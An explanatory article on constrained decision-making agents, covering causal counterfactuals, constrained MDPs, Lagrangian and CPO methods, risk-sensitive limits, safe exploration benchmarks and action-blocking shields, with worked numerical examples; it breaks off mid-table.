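# Constrained decision-making agents: safety constraints and the counterfactual evaluation of their actions

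## Agents that choose actions, and the causal models used to judge them

A decision-making agent is a system that chooses a sequence of actions in pursuit of an objective, such as a robot that picks its route through a hospital or a language model that runs commands on a computer. Designers usually also want the robot not to knock people over and the language model to leave other people's files untouched. An agent that has to work within limits like these is a constrained agent. The two main questions about such an agent are what it may do, and what its choice brought about compared with what would have happened had it chosen otherwise. Answering the second question is called counterfactual evaluation.

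Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward, provides the usual model of an agent and its surroundings. Causal inference, the study of how to reason from data to causes, gives a meaning to "would have happened". Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, note that the two disciplines developed with almost no contact, although both deal with the consequences of actions. One of their examples is a car in danger of a collision. Before acting, the car's controller has to predict whether braking hard will avoid the accident. Afterwards, an investigator may ask whether the hard braking prevented it, and the information that was enough for the prediction may not be enough to answer that question.

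### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. The agent then receives a numerical reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. The word "Markov" refers to this restriction, which means that earlier history has no influence unless the state records it. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1.

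In symbols, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write it, an MDP is a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, r(s, a) is the reward, and γ is the discount factor. A policy π is a rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of each action the agent may take, written π(a | s). The return of a single run is the discounted sum of its rewards:

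r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The return varies by chance from run to run, so the usual measure of a policy is its expected return J(π), the average return over all the runs the policy could produce. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the largest J.

Suppose a robot at a fork must choose between a fast corridor and a slow one. The floor is wet with probability 0.2, but the robot cannot see whether it is. The robot falls only if it goes fast on a wet floor. In the MDP for this choice, "fast" leads to a fall with probability 0.2 and to a safe arrival with probability 0.8, while "slow" always leads to a safe arrival. The fast corridor is worth 10 in deliveries and the slow one 6, not counting damage from falls.

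### Where a single reward number falls short

Much of reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. On this view, a prohibition is a large negative reward. This works well enough for a flat ban. If each fall carries a penalty of w, the fast corridor is worth 10 − 0.2w, and any w above 20 makes the slow corridor the better choice. Skalse and Abate (2024) acknowledge in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any one policy that is fixed over time and does not randomise is optimal under some reward function.

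The difficulty arises when a limit allows a small amount of what it restricts. Suppose the robot's owner accepts a fall on one run in ten. The best policy within that limit is to toss a fair coin at the fork, which earns 8 on average and leads to a fall on 10% of runs. No value of w makes this the only best policy. If w is below 20, the robot should always go fast, and if w is above 20, it should always go slowly. At exactly 20, both corridors and every mixture of them are worth 6, so the robot has no reason to prefer the coin to going fast every time.

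Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a single reward function can reproduce a rule for combining several rewards only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. The rule "maximise J₂, provided that J₁ reaches a threshold" is not, except in the degenerate cases where the two rewards rank all policies alike, every policy meets the threshold, or no policy gets above it. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to put the right one on top. They defend this demanding standard by arguing that the search for a policy in a complicated environment rarely finds the best one, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters. The coin-tossing robot suggests that a laxer standard would not remove the problem entirely. The problem is one motive for the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which records costs separately from the reward and caps their expected total.

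Some requirements concern the pattern of a whole policy. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Four policies are acceptable, and no reward that depends only on the current step makes those four better than all the rest. A smaller example with two states and two actions shows why. The agent must use each action in exactly one state, which two policies do. If both policies are optimal, both actions must be equally good in each state, so a policy that uses the same action in both states is also optimal. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 for each setting, and in nearly all settings some sets had no matching reward function. Rewards that depend on the agent's history could capture more requirements,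 but they set these aside, partly because learning gets harder as the history grows.

A requirement can also concern what remains possible for an agent. Skalse and Abate give the example "You should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can satisfy without ever returning. In any one known environment, a designer could write an equivalent reward by listing every state from which the agent can return. But no single reward is equivalent to the requirement in all environments, and nobody has such a list for an agent that has to learn about unfamiliar surroundings.

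### Structural causal models

The MDP of the corridor contains the number 0.2 but doesn't represent where it comes from. This is enough to choose a policy, but not to analyze a particular fall after it happens. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) distinguishes predictions and plans, which an MDP supports, from counterfactuals, which require a structural causal model (SCM).

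An SCM is a set of equations that fix each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The definition in Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, has four parts:

- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model (these are the noise);
- variables V that the model explains;
- for each variable Vᵢ in V, a function vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the values of its direct causes, or "parents", and uᵢ for its noise;
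- a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables.

All the chance in the model sits in U. Once the background variables have their values, the equations settle everything else.

For the corridor, let the background variable W be 1 if the floor is wet, which has probability 0.2, and 0 if it is dry. The robot's policy determines the action A, with a coin toss as noise if the policy randomises. The remaining equation sets fall = 1 if A is fast and W = 1, and fall = 0 otherwise. Longer chains of decisions can be modelled the same way. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, write an MDP as an SCM in which the next state is a function of the current state, the action and a noise variable for that step, S₍ₜ₊₁₎ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ). Averaging over Uₜ recovers the MDP's transition probabilities.

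An intervention sets a variable to a fixed value by replacing its equation in the model with a constant. The other equations and the noise distribution stay the same. The notation do(A = fast) means that the action A is set to fast. The action then no longer depends on whatever normally determines it, so setting a variable can lead to very different conclusions from observing it.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

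In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels, associated with seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers association, the probability of y among cases where x occurred, written P(y | x). Doing covers intervention, the probability of y if someone brings x about, written P(y | do(x)). Imagining covers counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Pearl writes the probability of a counterfactual as P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred.

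In an invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the question of whether a drug helps has a different answer at each level. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. Doctors cannot see resistance, but they tend to prescribe the drug to patients with a symptom that only resistant patients develop. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. But 25% would survive if everybody took it, and 40% if nobody did. The drug does harm on average, and it looks effective only because doctors tend to give it to the patients it helps.

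The same equations can also be used to calculate how groups of patients whose outcomes are known would have fared under different treatment. Among untreated patients, about 2% of those who died would have lived with the drug, and only about 11% of those who survived would have survived with it. No trial could measure either figure directly, because it can't observe the same patient's outcome both with and without the drug.

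Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a version of this rule, showing that for almost all SCMs, data from a lower level leave some questions at the level above undecided. They also acknowledge critics, including Dawid, who questioned whether counterfactual statements mean anything, and Maudlin, who raised doubts about interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues reply that all three levels are well defined once one grants that an SCM represents the domain, though a critic can still reject that assumption. Counterfactual reasoning is routine in law, where civil courts ask whether the injury would have occurred but for the defendant's action.

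### The three steps, and one fall in a corridor

Given an SCM, answering a counterfactual question is a matter of calculation. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) sets out the standard procedure:

1. Abduction. Use what happened to update the probabilities of the noise, replacing P(u) with P(u | evidence).
2. Action. Replace the equation of the variable in question with the alternative value.
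3. Prediction. Compute the outcome from the altered equations and the updated noise.

Without the action step the procedure answers a question about seeing, and without the abduction step it answers one about doing.

Suppose the robot took the fast corridor and fell. Beforehand, the floor had a 20% chance of being wet, but the robot falls only on a wet floor, so the probability that W = 1 is now 1. If we set the action to slow and recompute, the floor is still wet but the robot does not fall. Going fast causes a fall 20% of the time, but this particular fall would certainly not have happened in the slow corridor.

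| What happened | Chance the floor was wet, given that | Action changed to | Chance of a fall in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went fast, fell | 1 | slow | 0 |
| Went fast, arrived safely | 0 | slow | 0 |
| Went slowly, arrived safely | 0.2 | fast | 0.2 |

In the last row, the robot would have arrived safely on any floor, so abduction from the evidence leaves the probability that the floor was wet at 0.2. The counterfactual therefore has the same answer as the forecast.

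The certainty about the fall depends on the robot having only one way to fall. If a motor fault also occurs on 5% of runs, independently of the floor, and topples the robot in either corridor, going fast leads to a fall with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.24, and going slowly with probability 0.05. After a fall in the fast corridor, the probability that the motor was faulty is 0.05 / 0.24, or about 21%, and in those cases the robot would have fallen in the slow corridor too. Using the 5% forecast here would understate that probability by a factor of about four, because the fall is evidence of a fault. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, follow Pearl in calling the remaining 79% the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the action, given that both occurred.

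The calculation follows the standard procedure, which, as *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) points out, assumes the same background conditions in the actual and the imagined case and explains the difference by a change in the equations. A backtracking reading keeps the equations and changes the background instead, so "had the robot gone slowly" raises the question of what earlier circumstance could have made it do so. The standard reading is the natural one for judging an action, since the aim is to compare two actions on the same floor. It still needs the right equations, and Lally and colleagues stress that many SCMs can fit the same MDP but give different counterfactuals.

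Fairness research adopted the same tools because a charge of discrimination is a causal claim. One of Pearl's examples is whether hiring records can prove an employer guilty of sex discrimination. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies one causal framework to both a university's grade predictor, which should not treat applicants differently by race or gender, and a recommender system that might manipulate its users' opinions to get clicks.

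## Limits on expected cost, and stricter kinds of limit

The owner of the robot at the fork would accept a fall on one run in ten, a tolerance that no single penalty for falling could express. In a CMDP, the designer states the tolerance directly as a limit on the expected total cost, where the cost measures how much each step violates a safety requirement. The framework goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs, and Kushwaha and colleagues describe it as the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning.

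### Reward under a limit

Suppose there are m costs, c₁ to cₘ, with limits d₁ to dₘ. Write Cᵢ(π) for the expected discounted total of cost i under policy π, the counterpart of the expected return J(π). The problem is then:

maximise J(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i from 1 to m

The policies that meet all the limits make up the feasible set, and the solution is the feasible policy with the largest J.

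When expected cost is limited, the best policy may need to randomise, as a single choice between two actions shows. The slow action has reward 1 and cost 0, the fast action has reward 3 and cost 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.25. If the agent goes fast with probability p, its expected reward is 1 + 2p and its expected cost is p. The best policy within the limit therefore goes fast with probability 0.25 and has an expected reward of 1.5. An agent that never randomises must always go slowly, for a reward of 1, because the cost of always going fast is four times the limit.

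For a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, but it may have to randomise. The example shows that a single constraint can make randomisation necessary, although Kushwaha and colleagues discuss it in connection with several.

When the environment is known and not too large, linear programming solves the problem exactly. The trick is to stop treating the action probabilities as the unknowns and to solve for how often the agent visits each combination of state and action:

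x(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

These visit frequencies are shares that add up to 1, and both reward and cost are linear in them. The program is:

- maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ);
- keep Σ x(s, a) cᵢ(s, a) / (1 − γ) ≤ dᵢ for every cost;
- keep Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s, where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s and the last sum runs over all s′ and a′;
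- keep every x(s, a) at zero or above.

The third line is a balance condition that requires visits to a state to match the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability that the policy takes action a in that state.

Kushwaha and colleagues leave out the factor 1/(1 − γ), and without it a limit can fail to rule out any policy. Suppose the agent repeats the fast/slow choice forever, with a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a limit of 2.5 on total discounted cost. The omitted factor is then 10, so the share of fast actions can be at most 0.25. Without it, the share only has to stay below 2.5, which is true of every policy.

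### The price of a unit of cost

Large problems call for a different approach, which puts a price on cost. The Lagrangian combines reward and cost in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σ λᵢ (Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ)

Each Lagrange multiplier λᵢ is zero or positive and sets the penalty per unit of cost i. When the multipliers are fixed, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − Σ λᵢcᵢ.

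In the example, subtracting λ from the value of the fast action makes it worth 3 − λ, while the slow action stays at 1. As with the penalty for falls, the agent always goes fast when λ is below 2 and always goes slowly when λ is above 2. When λ is exactly 2, the agent is indifferent between all values of p, including the right one.

The maximum of L at each value of λ is the dual function g(λ). Here it equals 3 − 0.75λ for λ up to 2, and 1 + 0.25λ for larger λ. Its minimum is 1.5, at λ = 2, which equals the reward of the best feasible policy. This value of λ is also the rate at which the best attainable reward rises as the designer loosens the limit, so moving the limit from 0.25 to 0.35 raises that reward by 0.2.

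A fixed penalty is chosen before training, so it cannot single out the best mixture. Larger problems show the same abrupt switch. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost to leaving a narrower safe region. With a penalty of 1, the robot incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to collect any reward.

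A designer could search between 1 and 5, but would have to train an agent for each guess. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody can convert a safety specification into the right penalty and check it before running the algorithm. They add that even a penalty that is right for the finished policy does nothing to keep the agent within the limit during training.

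### Strong duality and the policy it fails to pick out

Strong duality holds when the lowest value of the dual function equals the reward of the best feasible policy, as it did at 1.5. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that it holds for CMDPs if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition).

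The result is not obvious, because action probabilities multiply over several steps, so expected reward is not a concave function of the policy. The proof uses visit frequencies instead. Averaging the frequencies of two policies gives the frequencies of some third policy, which has the average of their expected rewards and the average of their expected costs. The best attainable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit. In the fast/slow problem, it equals 1 + 2d until the limit d reaches 1, and the multiplier is the slope of this line, 2.

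Paternain and colleagues extended the theorem to neural networks that can closely imitate any policy. If the action probabilities in each state are off by at most ε in total, the visit frequencies are off by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε for a discount factor γ of 0.99. Uncertainty about the environment is a more serious obstacle. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range and the agent has to prepare for the worst case. In this example, the two values differ unless the range shrinks to a single number.

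Even where strong duality holds, it shows that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value but doesn't identify a policy. The 2019 paper presented its theorem as support for algorithms that learn the multiplier and the policy together, and claimed that these algorithms converge to the optimal solution. Two years later the same four researchers showed that such algorithms can fail to find an optimal policy.

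*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small monitoring task as a counterexample. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it has to go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Under the best policy, the agent chooses between its two options with equal probability at every step, so it spends a third of its time at each of the three places.

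Suppose we replace the requirements with rewards, so that a step at the base earns 1 and a step at each site earns that site's multiplier. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, the most the rules allow. If one site's multiplier exceeds both 1 and the other multiplier, the agent stays at that site forever. The coin-tossing policy is optimal only when both multipliers equal 1, and in that case every other policy is optimal too.

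Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that the difficulty is widespread. An unconstrained MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. So when the solution to the constrained problem must randomise, at least one other policy scores equally well under the correct Lagrange multiplier, and knowing the multiplier isn't enough to identify the solution.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

In practice nobody knows the correct price in advance, and the usual algorithm adjusts it during training:

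λ ← max(0, λ + α (C(π) − d))

Here α is the step size. The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it. In the fast/slow problem, with α = 0.4 and a starting price of 1.95, the updates are as follows.

| Round | Price | Better action | Cost | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | fast | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.25 | slow | 0 | 2.15 |
| 3 | 2.15 | slow | 0 | 2.05 |
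| 4 | 2.05 | slow | 0 | 1.95 |

The cycle then repeats. On average the agent goes fast a quarter of the time and earns 1.5, as it should. But an engineer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets an agent that either always goes fast or always goes slowly.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed the same switching in the monitoring task. In one experiment they used policies prepared for every value of the multipliers, so only the multipliers changed. The chance of staying at a site jumped from 0 to 1 when its multiplier passed 1. The agent did not spend the required third of its time there in any single round, but it did on average over all rounds.

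When the policy and the multiplier were learned together, the policy lagged behind. The multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy switched only after about 390,000, because the agent had to relearn what to do under the new multiplier. The shortfall kept growing in the meantime, so the violations were larger than in the experiment without the lag.

To fix this, they keep updating the multiplier after training and feed it to the policy as part of the state, so that it records how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability 1 and the reward comes within a small margin of the best possible. In a larger test, the agent had to watch four regions for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

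That is a good solution for patrolling, where an agent can make up today's missed visits tomorrow. It is less attractive when the cost is an injury, since a week without accidents does not undo an earlier one. Another option is to average the policies from all the rounds into a single randomised policy, which recovers the quarter in the fast/slow problem. This is awkward for neural networks, because averaging their parameters does not average their behaviour, and storing every network from the training run is impractical.

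### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, computes the multiplier from scratch at every update. It also keeps each new policy close to the last one, inside a "trust region". CPO measures the difference between the two policies with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they choose actions with identical probabilities and grows as those probabilities become less alike.

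The update relies on the advantage A(s, a), the amount by which action a in state s beats the current policy's average choice there. A_C(s, a) is the same quantity for cost. From the current policy πₖ, the ideal update is the policy π that maximises the expected advantage E[A(s, a)] subject to two conditions:

C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d, and average KL(π ‖ πₖ) ≤ δ

The actions in these expectations come from the new policy but the states come from the old one, so the algorithm can use data it already has. This is an approximation, which is why the new policy must not move far. In practice an update takes five steps:

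1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Estimate from the records how reward, cost and KL divergence change with the policy's parameters, and how far the current cost is from the limit.
3. Find the change of parameters that raises reward most, treating reward and cost as straight lines and the KL divergence as a quadratic curve.
4. If no change inside the trust region would meet the limit, ignore reward and take the step that lowers cost fastest.
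5. Shorten the proposed step until the sampled estimates of cost and divergence satisfy both conditions.

With exact estimates, an agent in the fast/slow problem that starts by going fast 10% of the time would gradually raise that share to 25% and stop there. It would reach this mixture without having to switch between always going fast and always going slow.

Achiam and colleagues also bound the expected cost after a single ideal update. The new policy's expected cost is at most d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)², where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The bound is weak for typical settings. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it allows the expected cost to exceed d by about 1,400 times ε, or 14 when ε is only 0.01. The practical algorithm also only approximates the update that the bound covers. To leave a margin for error, Achiam and colleagues had the algorithm constrain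 an inflated cost that included the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

The experiments support CPO more strongly than the bound does. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots, from a simple point to a humanoid, to run in circles or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there. A multiplier method with the same kind of trust region usually met the limit eventually but exceeded it along the way. Under that method, the four-legged robot kept roughly to the limit until it learned to run, at around update 350, and then its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the simplest robots within the limit but could cut their reward substantially.

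Two years later, Ray and colleagues tested CPO on a harder set of tasks and were surprised to find that it performed poorly compared with multiplier methods. Achiam was an author of both papers, so a rival's careless implementation is unlikely to explain the result. Kushwaha and colleagues note that CPO depends on reliable cost estimates, which are hard to obtain in complicated environments. This may partly explain its poor performance.

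### Average cost, rare disasters and single steps

All the methods so far limit average cost, which can hide rare, severe failures. For example, one hypothetical delivery robot completes 98 of every 100 runs without incident and has a collision with a cost of 10 on each of the other two. Another scrapes a shelf once on every run, at a cost of 0.2. Both have an expected cost of 0.2 per run.

| Kind of limit | Limit in this example | Robot that collides | Robot that scrapes |
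|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | average total of at most 0.25 | 0.2, met | 0.2, met |
| Probability of violation | total of 1 or more on at most 1% of runs | 2%, broken | 0%, met |
| Worst tail (CVaR) | average of at most 1 over the worst 5% of runs | 4, broken | 0.2, met |
| Every step | at most 1 on any step | 10, broken | 0.2, met |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen fraction of outcomes, taken from the worst end. For the robot that collides, the worst 5% of runs consist of 2% that cost 10 and 3% that cost nothing, so the CVaR is 4. If a collision cost 1,000 instead of 10, the CVaR would rise to 400, but a limit on the probability of violation would make no distinction between the two cases because it ignores how bad violations are.

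If costs are never negative, a limit on expected cost also limits how often disasters can happen. For example, if the average cost is at most 0.25, no more than 2.5% of runs can cost 10 or more. Whether 2.5% is acceptable depends on what a cost of 10 represents.

Some of the stricter limits fit the CMDP framework with little change. To limit the probability of a crash, a designer can end the run at the first crash and assign it a cost of 1, so that the expected cost equals the probability of crashing. This is exact only without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that always crashes at step 100 has an expected cost of only 0.37, so it would satisfy a limit of 0.4. CVaR is not linear in the visit frequencies, so it generally needs specialised algorithms.

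Limits on every step suit cases where a single excess can harm equipment or a patient. Kushwaha and colleagues' examples include motor torque, drug doses and the distance between vehicles. Such limits can reduce the reward an agent can achieve. In the fast/slow problem, a ceiling of 0.25 on the cost of each step rules out the fast action altogether and lowers the best reward from 1.5 to 1. Engineers often enforce these limits outside the learning algorithm, for instance with shields, which block or replace unsafe actions. No method can enforce a limit when every available action breaks it.

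Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, reject expected cost as a definition of safety because it spreads the danger at one moment over a whole trajectory. They argue that a car has to keep its distance all the time, not just on average. They divide control between a regular controller, which optimizes performance, and an emergency controller, which is designed to keep the system inside a set of safe states even if the regular controller makes the worst possible choice.

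Under a fixed pair of policies, the probability of staying in the safe set for n steps shrinks roughly like Λⁿ, where Λ is at most 1. The emergency controller learns to make Λ as large as possible. Even a Λ of 0.999 leaves only about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 steps. Permanent safety requires Λ to equal 1, and Lin and colleagues assume that some emergency policy meets the safety requirement. If none does, the method can only delay failure.

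None of these limits helps if the cost function omits the harm in question. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints merely move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost. They answer that methods for learning rewards from human judgments can also learn costs, and that prohibitions should transfer between tasks better than rewards do. For example, a cost for striking a person applies when assembling any product, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another. The claim about transfer is plausible, but they offer it as a conjecture and don't test it.

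### Safety while the agent is still learning

A learning agent has to try actions, some of which may be dangerous, but the CMDP problem constrains only the final policy. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe that many CMDP algorithms are safe only once they have converged. For safe exploration, they require that the policy πₙ satisfy C(πₙ) ≤ d in every training episode n, even though the agent doesn't yet fully know the environment.

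No algorithm can promise this for an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment, because the agent would have no grounds for calling any policy safe. Vignola and colleagues therefore assume that the agent has a prior model of the environment, perhaps from a simulator or earlier data, and that the model's error has a known bound. They also assume that at least one policy keeps expected cost below the limit, by some margin, in every environment compatible with that model.

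Their algorithm draws several possible versions of the environment from the model and accepts only policies that satisfy a slightly tightened limit in all of them. It also requires each policy to visit situations the model is uncertain about, unless the most rewarding policy is already informative enough. As data accumulate, the possible versions become more alike, and policies that once looked too risky become acceptable.

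The proof of safety requires at least one of the sampled versions to be close to the real environment. If each sample has a 1% chance of being close enough, about 300 samples give 95% confidence that at least one is. But in the bound, this chance shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables. If the chance is 1% for each variable separately, two variables require about 30,000 samples. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer were enough in practice, so the evidence that the practical version is safe comes more from tests than from the theorem. The theorem limits the expected cost in each episode, so an individual episode can still exceed the limit.

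### Benchmarks since Safety Gym

OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, an early attempt to make such methods comparable, on 21 November 2019. Ray and colleagues complained that earlier papers had used different environments and evaluation procedures. The suite has 18 simulated control tasks with separate rewards and costs, plus 9 environments for checking whether an agent can do the job when safety is ignored. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

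Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the final policy's reward, its compliance with the limits, and the average cost over all of training. The average cost distinguishes between two agents whose final policies are equally safe when one had thousands more collisions during training. It covers all of the agent's experience, including exploratory actions that separate test runs would leave out. Ray and colleagues also ran algorithms without constraints to check that the tasks were not trivially safe, and found that agents that did well at the task did not automatically behave safely.

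*GUARD* (Generalized Unified Safe Reinforcement Learning Development Benchmark) extends Safety Gym and combines it with other software in a platform to which researchers can add their own algorithms and tasks. In 2026, Vignola and colleagues used Safety Gym to test a version of their algorithm that replaces the statistical model in their proofs with a group of neural networks. They also ran the method on robotic hardware and report that it learned safely there, which is evidence that simulated tasks alone cannot provide.

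Lin and colleagues tested their pair of controllers on a small grid and on a driving task from Safety Gymnasium, and report that it was effective and reliable compared with other methods. But they kept the layout of the driving task fixed. An agent can memorize a single layout, which the designers of Safety Gym had tried to prevent, so the result is weak evidence of how the controllers would perform with obstacles in new places.

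## Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield is a separate component that checks each of an agent's actions against a model of the environment and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. It does not depend on how the agent learns or what its rewards are, so an engineer can put the same shield around a neural network or a policy that acts at random.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) presented the classical design in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They wanted an agent to be safe both during and after training.

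### A shield for a water tank

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save heating energy, although nobody knows exactly how energy use depends on the water level. Water leaves at 0 to 1 litre per second and, when the valve is open, enters at 1 to 2 litres per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and every valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

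Constructing and using the shield takes four steps:

1. Write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". G(level < 100) forbids overflow, and G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close) requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds.
2. Write a simplified model of the environment, called a safety abstraction, that keeps only what matters for the rule. For the tank, this means the water level and the bounds on the flows, but not the energy use.
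3. Combine the rule and the abstraction into a game in which the environment is the opponent and may do anything the abstraction permits. Then compute the winning region, the set of states from which some way of acting keeps the rule for ever, whatever the opponent does.
4. While the agent runs, keep track of the current state and allow an action only if every possible next state is in the winning region.

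Any violation of the rule must show up after finitely many steps and be impossible to repair later. "The tank never overflows" qualifies, but "the tank is eventually full" does not, because there is always more time to fill it.

An algorithm can find the winning region by starting with all the states that do not break the rule. It removes any state in which every action might lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The game for the tank has 602 states, most of them winning.

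Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which can add 6 litres if nothing flows out. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. After the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may open again, so an open valve has to stay open until the level reaches 4 litres. The shield has to look ahead like this because some violations become unavoidable long before they happen.

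### Offering actions or correcting them

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, so the learning algorithm must be able to handle a changing list. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose and replaces the action only if it is unsafe, so it also works with a finished policy that can't be retrained.

When a shield replaces an unsafe action, it complicates learning because the environment responds to an action the agent didn't propose. The designer can punish the agent for the unsafe proposal or credit the proposal with the replacement's reward. Punishing unsafe proposals makes them less attractive but may not eliminate them, and crediting them gives the agent no reason to stop making them, so the shield has to stay in place after training with either method. To reduce disruption, the agent can rank actions so that the shield executes the highest-ranked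 safe one.

### Safety and permissiveness

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is safe, meaning that any policy run through it obeys the rule. They also prove that it is permissive, meaning that it does not interfere with policies that are already safe.

Both guarantees assume that the agent starts in the winning region and that the abstraction is conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment can do. The abstraction may also include things that never happen, and the shield then blocks more than necessary. If the outflow never fell below half a litre per second, opening the valve at 94 litres would be harmless, but a shield based on the original bounds would still forbid it. Permissiveness therefore means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, the action could lead to a violation of the rule.

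Classical shields also treat any positive probability of failure as unsafe. The robot at the fork falls on 20% of fast runs, so a classical shield would always make it take the slow corridor. If a motor fault can topple the robot in either corridor, neither action is safe and the winning region is empty. Such cases need a shield that accepts some probability of failure.

### Small allowances that add up

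Some shields allow any action that raises the risk only slightly. A δ-shield compares the risk of an action, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, with the lowest risk attainable from the same state. With δ = 0.5, it allows an action whose risk is at most twice the lowest.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this fails. A run has three stages. At each of the first two, the agent can take a shortcut with a 10% chance of disaster or a detour with none. The last stage carries a 10% risk whatever the agent does. Suppose the total probability of disaster must not exceed 20%. One shortcut brings the total to 19% (1 − 0.9²), which is acceptable, but two bring it to 27.1% (1 − 0.9³).

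At each of the first two stages, the shortcut has a risk of 0.19 and the detour a risk of 0.1, so the δ-shield allows the shortcut both times. A shield that enforces the limit has to track whether the agent has already taken a shortcut.

The comparison also fails when the lowest attainable risk is zero. Any multiple of zero is zero, so the δ-shield blocks every risky action, as a classical shield would. An additive version instead allows a fixed increase in risk, but these increases can accumulate in the same way.

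### Why no shield can guarantee both

Heck and colleagues prove with a small example that memory is not enough to restore both guarantees. A coin toss sends the agent left or right. On either side, it can take a safe action or a risky one that always ends in disaster. The limit on the probability of disaster is 0.5.

| Policy | On the left | On the right | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
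| A | risky | safe | 0.5, within the limit |
| B | safe | risky | 0.5, within the limit |
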